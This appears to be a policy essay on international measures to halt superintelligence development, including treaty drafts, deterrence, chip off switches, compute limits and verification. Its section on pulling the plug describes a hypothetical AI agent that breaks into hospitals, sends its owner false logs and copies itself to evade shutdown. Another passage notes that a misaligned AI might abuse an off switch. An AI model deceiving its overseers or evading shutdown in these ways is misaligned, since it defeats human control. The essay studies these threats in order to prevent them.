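Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would deprive the world of some benefits of more capable AI, end the United States' lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. But they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that racing would be more dangerous in nearly every respect. Readers who think the risk is much smaller will find the drawbacks of a halt harder to accept.

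The agreement also lets countries keep their existing chips and run existing AI on them. This makes it easier to accept, but a country might be able to break out quickly. If members decommissioned the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because they believe that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce would be enough. But members might not be willing to enforce the agreement against the United States or China.

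In his August 2025 talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged other weak points. He said inspectors would struggle to find small data centres or to prove that nobody was doing banned research. The United States and China might each divert some chips before the count began and assign a few top scientists to a secret project. More warning would make this easier, because a government that knew inspectors were coming in a year could build a hidden site first.

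He also warned that an agreement might come too late. Inspectors can track a few thousand leading researchers, but if AI systems do most of the research, inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for. Scher and colleagues designed their limits mainly to prevent training, and say that controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive. According to Amodei, AI was already speeding up the development of its successors in 2026, so a new draft would probably need those controls from the start.

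Both MIRI drafts borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, although Kreps and colleagues, in their RAND collection, collectively consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. Scher and colleagues claim only that these precedents show such measures are feasible, and accept that they might not work for AI. They don't expect governments to adopt the full text at once, and suggest six stages, beginning with joint declarations and voluntary disclosures. The second stage includes a hotline like the one the White House has taken steps towards.

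### Should a treaty license unilateral force?

A treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. Scher and colleagues prefer to write it down, because a clear threat deters better and a written clause can restrict how states use force. MIRI's summary adds that governments that understood the danger might attack anyway, and the agreement is meant to prevent this by giving them other options first.

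Both arguments have some merit. The public statement could be especially valuable, since a country whose data centre has just exploded needs to know whether a wider war is coming. The other restrictions are weaker than they look. A government trying to cripple a rival's economy could cite Article XII and choose its own evidence, and under the November agreement the United States or China could then block the review. A great power might agree in peacetime to the ban on reprisals, but no attacker could safely rely on that promise, because the victim's leaders would be under the greatest pressure to hit back just when the ban applied.

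Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not restrain a determined state, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A critic who has run several wargames of a similar halt says that the halt often breaks down, and wants to make it harder for countries to leave.

To reduce the danger of a hasty attack without giving anyone a new veto, the drafters could require a state to present its evidence to the council before using force, and to wait a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, for the accused to open the site. A state facing a real emergency might ignore the rule. In any other case, the accused would have a last chance to prove its innocence, and other governments would see the evidence before any attack.

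## Sharing control of an off switch

The joint off switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for MAIM could stop a dangerous AI project with far less risk of war than a missile strike. They would also help rivals advance AI at a similar, regulated pace. After a false alarm, the owner could restart the computers.

Barnett and Scher observed in 2025 that plans for an off switch still had no concrete goal. Their open questions include who should control it, when to press it, and how to protect it from hackers or from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

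### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would divide control between a central organisation, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, and its member states. The organisation would hold most frontier chips at its few sites, develop the most advanced AI, and monitor how those systems interact with the outside world.

The organisation would punish more serious violations more severely. Minor offenders would lose access to the most advanced models, more serious offenders would lose access to all advanced models, and the worst would also lose access to general computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

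Member states would have their own ways to stop dangerous work. About 30 per cent of them (the strategy's figure is only illustrative) could together switch off chips remotely, even if the organisation objected. This threshold would be low enough to prevent a coalition from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to vote, but too high for a handful of governments to abuse the switch. The switch would also work on chips that a defecting state had kept on its own territory. As a last resort, any state could attack a site by itself.

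The voting rule is a serious weakness. In an organisation of 100 countries, 30 with hardly any advanced chips could switch off everyone else's and lose little themselves. The United States and China could not trigger the switch even if they voted together, so a great power that felt threatened would still have to resort to sabotage or missiles. Weighting votes by computing power would instead give the United States sole control of the switch, because it has enough computing power to trigger it alone and all other countries combined do not.

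MSADS would begin in Europe. France, Britain and other willing countries would form a coalition and warn that they might escalate against any state that automated AI research outside a cooperative framework. They would keep the exact threshold vague and also offer cooperation. The proposal leaves open whether this would do more good than harm. That doubt is reasonable, because few people would believe a French threat to strike American data centres, and making it could alienate the United States, whose consent the plan needs.

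### Chips that need permission to run

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose owner has hidden it, shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. Several designs therefore make a chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes doing this with firmware, the basic software built into a chip. A regulator would issue each chip a digitally signed licence for a set amount of work, and the chip would halt once it had done that amount.

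Firmware is relatively quick to deploy, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single point. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip instead. Each would work as follows:

1. The circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it to the key-holder.
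2. The key-holder uses a secret key to sign a licence that works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data, and the chip's calculations fail.

An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and considers stopping a government that physically holds the chips a more ambitious goal. An agreement between the United States and China would have to meet that more ambitious goal.

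Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc* that industrial AI chips should run only if three major international bodies all sign a permission once a week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in a global emergency, to give people time to prepare.

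The same weekly signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not exempt an army or single out a country. They also could not stop one violator without stopping everyone, which makes the design poorly suited to routine enforcement. Petrie's licences are specific to each chip, so they could be used to shut down one data centre and leave the rest running, but they could also be used to punish a political opponent.

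A permission renewed weekly might let a project run for up to seven days after the decision to stop it. If AI had made research ten times faster, the project could make ten weeks of ordinary progress in that time. Shorter permissions would stop it sooner, but a network failure would then be more likely to halt innocent users. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even hand-delivered storage devices as a backup.

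A more selective design would stop only forbidden work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could prove to outsiders what the chip had done without revealing the owner's secrets, or block a training run above an agreed size. But in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge that the processor may be unable to recognise misuse, because the harm often depends on how people use the result.

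These designs build on existing technology, including open-source security hardware such as OpenTitan, but an internationally trusted switch needs much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) describes the measures for controlling chips as proposed but not yet finalised.

Companies have been working on their own switches. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its emergency response after the Hugging Face incident and wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. Such a shutdown could help OpenAI handle an accident, but it would not reassure Beijing, because a company can decline to use its own switch.

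### Who should hold the keys?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, issue the licences. Whoever captured that authority would control the chips, so Petrie recommends splitting the power to sign licences among several independent parties.

When chips need permission to run, a key-holder votes to halt them by refusing to sign. If any h of the n key-holders can halt the chips, the chips need n − h + 1 signatures to keep running. The table shows this for five key-holders.

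| Who can halt the chips | Signatures required to run | Likely error | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 5 | One false alarm or missed signature stops everyone | One state holds the rest to ransom |
| Any three | 3 | Three allies act on the same bad intelligence, or too few recognise a real breach | Three states gang up on two |
| All five together | 1 | One doubter keeps a dangerous project running | An offender signs for itself |

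Buterin's proposal lets any one of the three bodies halt the chips. This makes a dangerous project easy to stop, but each additional body with that power is another possible source of false alarms. Aarne and Petrie point to a worse problem. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could sabotage every rival without an attack, by refusing to sign for their chips. Their computers would stop while its own kept running.

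Requiring a majority prevents one state from doing this, but it needs other key-holders whom both the United States and China trust. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto anyway, because a hostile majority could, for instance, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. The 30 per cent rule in MSADS is closer to letting any one state halt the chips. With 20 members, six could halt them, so running the chips would require 15 signatures.

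If every key-holder must agree to a halt, each can veto its own shutdown. The switch is therefore hard to abuse but almost useless against a key-holder that breaks the rules. It would work mainly against countries without a key, much like the joint enforcement by the United States and China in MIRI's November agreement.

The number of signatures required also affects what a thief or saboteur could do. If a chip needs all five, stealing four keys achieves nothing, but destroying one key and its backups would disable every chip. If one signature is enough, a single stolen key defeats the switch. Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several places and use different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from either attack.

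For guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring all the major powers to approve any change to what the chips may do, and having each set of rules expire after, say, three months. If the powers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. One state could then block a new restriction but could not shut everything down by refusing to sign. With only three powers, though, two could still threaten a shutdown to force concessions from the third.

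For emergencies, negotiators could let any one key-holder order a short pause that ends unless a majority renews it. If each of five key-holders could order two three-day pauses a year, false alarms and malicious orders could halt computing for at most 30 days a year. Each pause would give inspectors three days to visit a suspected site. An accused state could still use its own pauses to obstruct its rivals.

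### Chips outside the scheme

Existing chips do not contain Petrie's security circuits, and he expects new hardware would take years to design and manufacture. Replacing the old chips would take longer. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the switch, the old ones would still provide 10 per cent of the total after almost three years, and 1 per cent after five and a half. The switch could not achieve the full range of cuts that Buterin wants until then.

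Some old chips would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach the training limit in MIRI's draft in about three days. Buterin accepts that a hardware switch is only a stopgap, because a laptop may be able to do what a supercomputer did five years earlier.

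### Trusting the hardware

China would have good reason to distrust a switch designed in America. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from rival countries could design the hardware together and justify each choice, or that each side could supply its own processor and the chip would lock if the two disagreed.

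Inspectors would also have to check the factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed device if 1,000 had secret flaws. If 5,000 did, the chance would exceed 99 per cent.

A flaw in the off switch that only one country knew about could make cheating worthwhile. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an open race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating when its chance of winning the race exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. A state that could run its own chips freely while its rivals' chips obeyed the rules might well expect better odds than that. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement may be more stable if the hardware only reports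 violations and does not act as an off switch, because the cheater's rivals could then respond at once with their own unrestricted chips.

### Pulling the plug in the United States

Cutting the electricity, which might seem to avoid these technical problems, faces legal obstacles in the United States. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report published in October, found that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and lawfully. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site.

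Colgan and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs in a rented data centre and breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending its owner false logs. The agent uses a modified model that the original developer can't control. Officials could try to cut the agent's network access or have the data centre's operator shut it down, and would cut power from the grid only if everything else failed. Even then, backup generators or batteries might keep the computers running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent grid disconnections. If the companies involved refused to help, officials would realistically need a court order, and the agent might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled.

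The report covers only American law, and Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Their finding matters most for a moderate danger, when officials would be more likely to wait for permission. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to stop it.

Chips that need permission to run would get around part of this problem. They would stop without a signed permission even if a data center had backup power, and nobody would have to order a utility to cut the electricity. But the United States would need a law requiring companies to install the chips, and probably another allowing foreign key-holders to stop American computers. A president who agreed to a joint off switch before Congress passed these laws would be making a promise the government might not be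 able to keep.

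## Setting the limit and detecting a breach

Before anyone can act against a project, someone has to decide that it has gone too far. Under MAIM, the main red line is an activity, fully automated AI research, which is called an intelligence recursion. MIRI's drafts mostly set numerical limits. They ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring above 10²² FLOP, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

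Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, less compute than it took to train models already in use, because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A single run slightly over the limit would therefore not be catastrophic, and other states would have some time to respond to the breach.

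MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets three conditions for a red line that can deter. The table applies them to both kinds.

| Condition | Fully automated AI research | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line | Probably met, though a project may cross it very late | Met only while dangerous AI needs large training runs |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Hardly, without access to the company | Yes at declared sites, with difficulty at hidden ones |
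| States can communicate the line clearly | Governments could disagree about what "fully" means | Yes, once they agree how to count operations |

### Creeping past a vague line

AI takes over research gradually. A laboratory might let AI write most of its code, then fix the bugs, then choose some of the experiments, and no single step would look like a reason for war. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", a term strategists use for a series of encroachments that are each too small to justify a response.

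A government could set the limit earlier, at AI that can automate research, but a breach would be hard to detect. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they can improve a finished one with further training or with software that lets it use tools. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same predictions with less access to the model.

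A recursion may also leave little time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that one could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence. Even months could be too short. In Barnett and Scher's example, a rival needed six months to respond. If the recursion made research ten times faster, the project would make five years of ordinary progress in that time.

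OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows how blurred this line is. It announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Before June, the company's agents put in fewer workdays than the people in its research organisation, but by mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and they had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

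In November, OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI said humans were still central. On a strict reading of "fully autonomous", then, nobody had crossed the line by late 2026, although AI was doing a large and growing share of the work.

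Anthropic has a more precise threshold, but people still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. The threshold in its safety policy is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by AI doing AI research. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, and was commenting on a METR investigation inside Anthropic. According to *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half, almost entirely because of AI.

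This is the best evidence so far against using an activity as a trigger for force. The company was cooperating, the definition included a number, and METR had seen internal evidence, yet informed people still disagreed about the result. China would have had to make the same judgement about an American company from outside, with a war at stake. The doubling also came while people were still in charge, so a rival that waited for full autonomy would already have allowed much of the acceleration to happen.

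### Whether a vague threat can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They cite the American warnings about cyberattacks on the power grid, and the law, where deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" constrain behaviour well. They still reject thresholds that are too vague, such as "AGI". They propose starting with an ambiguous line and letting governments clarify it through regular talks.

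They are right that ambiguity can make a cautious government stay well short of the limit. MIRI accepts that risk-averse leaders may hold back from a project that rivals would probably ruin, even if the expected gain favours trying. But the comparisons with cyberattacks and with the legal term "reasonable" are both weaker than they look. Everyone can see when hackers black out a country, so only the severity of the response is uncertain, whereas a recursion can happen without outsiders noticing. Courts decide what "reasonable" means in each case, and no court could do that for the United States and China.

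Keeping a safe distance from automated research would also have meant giving up tools that AI researchers now use all day, which OpenAI did not do in 2026. If China had intended to deter OpenAI, American officials would have needed to know which uses of AI in research China would tolerate. Long talks on that subject would come close to negotiating an agreement.

### Threatening an attack to get information

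MIRI objects that using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, is circular. The threat works only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. MIRI thinks a state could avoid the circularity by threatening to sabotage things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. A state that gained access this way would also have to examine very carefully whatever its rival chose to show.

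A state could break the circle more safely by objecting to any very large data centre that refuses inspectors. Satellites can spot such sites, so the state would not first have to prove what the computers are doing. Similarly, Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections would help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. MIRI wants those earlier lines drawn at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Both sides therefore move towards limits on quantities, though they disagree about how soon the limits should apply.

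### How quickly a project could break a training limit

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a project keeps its chips at 40 per cent of that speed, the time for a training run is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 10¹⁵).

The costs below use the 2025 price and cover the chips alone.

| Chips | Rough cost | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
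|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 160 | $5 million | 2 days | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need about five years to complete a banned training run, so the limit of 16 chips fits the training limit well. Under MIRI's drafts, inspectors could enter a suspected site about six days after a complaint if the council voted at once, but a site with more than about 4,800 chips could start a banned run on the day of the complaint and finish before they arrived. Given the six months in Barnett and Scher's example, 160 chips would be enough. About 320 chips taken from a site just after one of the 90-day updates to the chip register could complete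 a banned run before the next update.

Inspectors could not rely on catching such runs in progress, so the limit on training depends on two other rules. An owner must get approval before a run starts, and any large cluster outside a monitored site is a breach even if its chips are idle. In practice, the ban on undeclared clusters matters most. Unlike a training run, an undeclared cluster remains a breach for as long as it exists, so inspectors can still find it months later.

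Negotiators would also have to define an operation. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, usually about twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. If the treaty counted every operation equally, a developer could reach the limit in half the time by using 8-bit operations, or get more useful training out of the same allowance by using 16-bit operations.

### Why a fixed number loses its value

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to about one after two and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. Progress can also come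 in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

MIRI's drafts therefore also restrict research into better methods. Inspectors monitoring a medium-sized training run would check that it uses only approved techniques, because an unfamiliar one would be a sign of forbidden research. Without the research ban, the numerical limits would go out of date. But the ban limits an activity, and it has some of the same vagueness as a ban on recursion, so MIRI's agreement can't avoid the problem that *Refining MAIM* finds in Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal.

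In December 2026, Anthropic revealed how far training methods had already improved. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released that year, including some that set new standards, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

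Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, guessed that a recent family of Claude models needed 3 × 10²⁶ low-precision operations, about what 50,000 H100s could supply. Nesov later halved the guess to 25,000 H100s in a LessWrong discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). An agency that made the same mistake about a rival would look for a site twice as large as the real one.

Errors in this direction are the dangerous ones for an agreement because they mean a secret project can be smaller than its rivals expect. A project with about 16,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP within six months. If the same capability needed only half as much computing, about 8,000 would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators might fail to trace about a million chips, which would be plenty for either project. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying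 compute, and another reader concluded that a pause could not last as long as its designers hoped.

This is less worrying for a limit of 10²⁴ than for a higher one. Nesov points out that a claim about "most" models doesn't rule out the strongest having used more than 10²⁶, and estimates that even the newest methods would need about 10²⁶ to match one of Anthropic's leading models. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower. If the computing required kept falling by two-thirds each year, that margin would disappear in a little over four years.

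A limit set close to the frontier has already proved too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would by itself miss some capable models, and that it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June the company has proposed 10²⁵ for American rules. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, which are vaguer criteria that would supplement the compute threshold.

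### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing the limit on pretraining loss instead. This measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further on particular skills, so a lower loss means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss captures gains in efficiency that a limit on computing misses, and Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

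A limit on loss misses the training that comes after pre-training, however. In Kaplan's data, three successive Claude models have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and brings its own safety risks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so scores badly on ordinary text.

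A limit on loss would be a poor trigger for sabotage because a rival can't measure a model's loss from outside. Inspectors would need access to each model. They would also need a common test, because companies calculate loss on different collections of text.

### What spies can see

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that governments will watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek-R1, which cost far less to build than comparable American models. A country that stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service could also look as if it were racing to superintelligence, and an attack on it might start a wider conflict.

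Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* does this for OpenAI by combining the company's reported power capacity with the types of chip Nvidia sold each year. Monitoring would need to extend beyond the famous companies, because Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest was in places such as cloud services and recommendation systems, from which a government could try to divert chips.

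Counting chips does not show how they are being used. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on that class of model to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to that class for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by moving other models onto the chips. A satellite measuring heat from the data centres would therefore have recorded almost no change.

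Some of the most important developments of 2026 became public only because companies disclosed them. In November, OpenAI published figures on its pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from them that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February, nine months before the disclosure. Other measures of capability did not speed up as much, so the change may be less dramatic than it sounds. Charts from Anthropic's Kaplan also included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) notes that the November model scored well above the best Claude model on sale.

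Foreign agencies may have known all this already. Arnold thinks Western laboratories are probably much easier to infiltrate than Chinese companies, which work closely with their government. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but they learn little about secret work that way. Each side might also spread false information to understate its progress. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress has probably learned enough to copy its work, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

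### What inspectors can see

Inspectors can count declared chips and check which jobs the chips run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job's purpose, user and chip-hours. Auditors would use these logs to calculate what share of computing goes into making AI more capable. In one example, a company that slows down cuts this share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

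That is accurate enough to show that a company has slowed down, but not to enforce a ban. If a company with 100,000 H100s hid 6 per cent of its computing, those 6,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five days. They would need 16 months to reach 10²⁶, so the same audit would do much more to stop a company from secretly training a frontier model.

Inspectors would have to work inside the company to judge whether AI has taken over the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators, as Amodei proposed for every frontier company. An American company could accept American evaluators much more easily than Chinese ones, but an international agreement would require both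 the United States and China to admit people they regard as potential spies.

| What a government needs to know | Spies and satellites | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Usually | Yes, if its owner declares it |
| Whether a few hundred chips are hidden somewhere | Only with luck or an informant | Only if records of chip sales or a tip lead them there |
| Whether the chips are training a model | Only with a source inside | Yes, at a monitored site |
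| Whether AI is directing the research | Only with a very good source inside | Only with access like an employee's |

Minimal MAIM, which has no inspections, relies on spies for the facts they find hardest to obtain. A hybrid such as MIRI's relies on inspectors at declared sites and spies everywhere else. The inspections make spying easier, because an intelligence agency that knows where most chips are can concentrate on finding the rest. A central authority without an intelligence service would still need states to tell it where to look. If only one project were permitted, any other frontier project would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose, but someone would still have to find it.

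States that want to limit automated research as well as training and chips could use the two kinds of limit for different purposes. An undeclared cluster is the better trigger for sanctions or force, because a government can show other countries evidence that the chips exist. Inspectors could also report on automated research, and an increase would be a reason to lower the limits on training and chips before they became outdated.

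## Judging how much time an attack would buy

An attack on an AI project may only delay superintelligence even if it hits every target, whether a rival government or an international body ordered the attack. Anyone who plans to rely on force therefore needs to estimate the delay and have an idea of how to use the time.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a project needs W more months of work with all its chips, and an attack destroys a share f of them. If the work slows down in proportion and the owner never replaces the chips, the project finishes after W/(1−f) months.

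Now suppose the owner replaces every chip after R months. If the project is still unfinished by then, it has done (1−f)R months' worth of work, and the total time is

R + W − (1−f)R = W + fR.

The table shows the results for a project with six months of work left, using an invented rebuilding time of one year.

| Share of chips destroyed | Months to finish, never rebuilt | Months to finish, rebuilt after a year |
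|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 90% | 60 | 17 |
| 99% | 600 | 18 |

If the owner can rebuild, the delay is at most fR, so no attack can delay the owner for longer than rebuilding takes. Destroying 99 per cent of the chips instead of 90 per cent gains the attacker only one more month. The attacker would gain far more time by stopping the owner from replacing the chips, whether by striking again or by cutting off supplies. An international body that could order every member to withhold chips might therefore delay the owner by years with a strike that would gain a lone rival 11 months. Withholding chips would work less well against a country that makes its own.

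The delay also depends on how much work the project has left when the attack comes. If only two weeks of work remain, destroying 90 per cent of its chips delays it by four and a half months. If a rival needed six months to respond, as in Barnett and Scher's example, a project with six months of work left would be finished by the time the rival acted.

### Copies, spare chips and better methods

The model assumes that the attack destroys chips but no progress. This is realistic if the owner keeps copies of the AI it is training. MIRI points out that developers track training closely and can go back to the last sound version, so they might lose only the work done since then. If the attack destroyed the only copy after six months of work, W would rise from 6 to 12 and the 17 months would become 23. But keeping a copy somewhere else is an obvious precaution, so an attacker shouldn't count on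 destroying the only one.

The model also assumes that the owner has no other chips to use. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers had less than half of the world's AI computing power, which suggests that other chips would be available. A frightened government could take over chips that were serving ordinary customers. If it replaced all the lost chips within a month, destroying 90 per cent of the project's chips would delay the work by less than a month.

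Dispersal lowers f. If a project spreads its chips evenly over ten sites and the attacker knows of only six, the attacker can destroy at most 60 per cent of them. The project then finishes in 15 months without rebuilding, or in about 13 if the owner rebuilds after a year. The drawback is that distant sites have to exchange data while they train a model together, but a government that expects an attack may accept this.

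Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the largest data centres are few and conspicuous. Both can be right, because an attacker might need to hit only a handful of sites to interrupt the leading project, but hundreds to stop the government from moving the work elsewhere.

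Improvements in training methods shorten the delay further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage is unlikely to halt AI permanently, because progress in algorithms and hardware doesn't depend on large clusters in particular places. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, and the owner could use each gain as it arrived, the 60 months in the table would shrink to about 20.

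Sabotage would cause a longer delay if the owner then stopped work to check its systems, which might take months. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could also leave the United States unable to trust its models for sensitive military work, even if American development continued. An attack that wasted little computing time could then still postpone the military advantage that China feared.

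### Stuxnet

The best-known case of sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* concluded that the worm failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge there, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number and stay hidden. MIRI puts the damage at about 11 per cent of the centrifuges that the worm could have affected.

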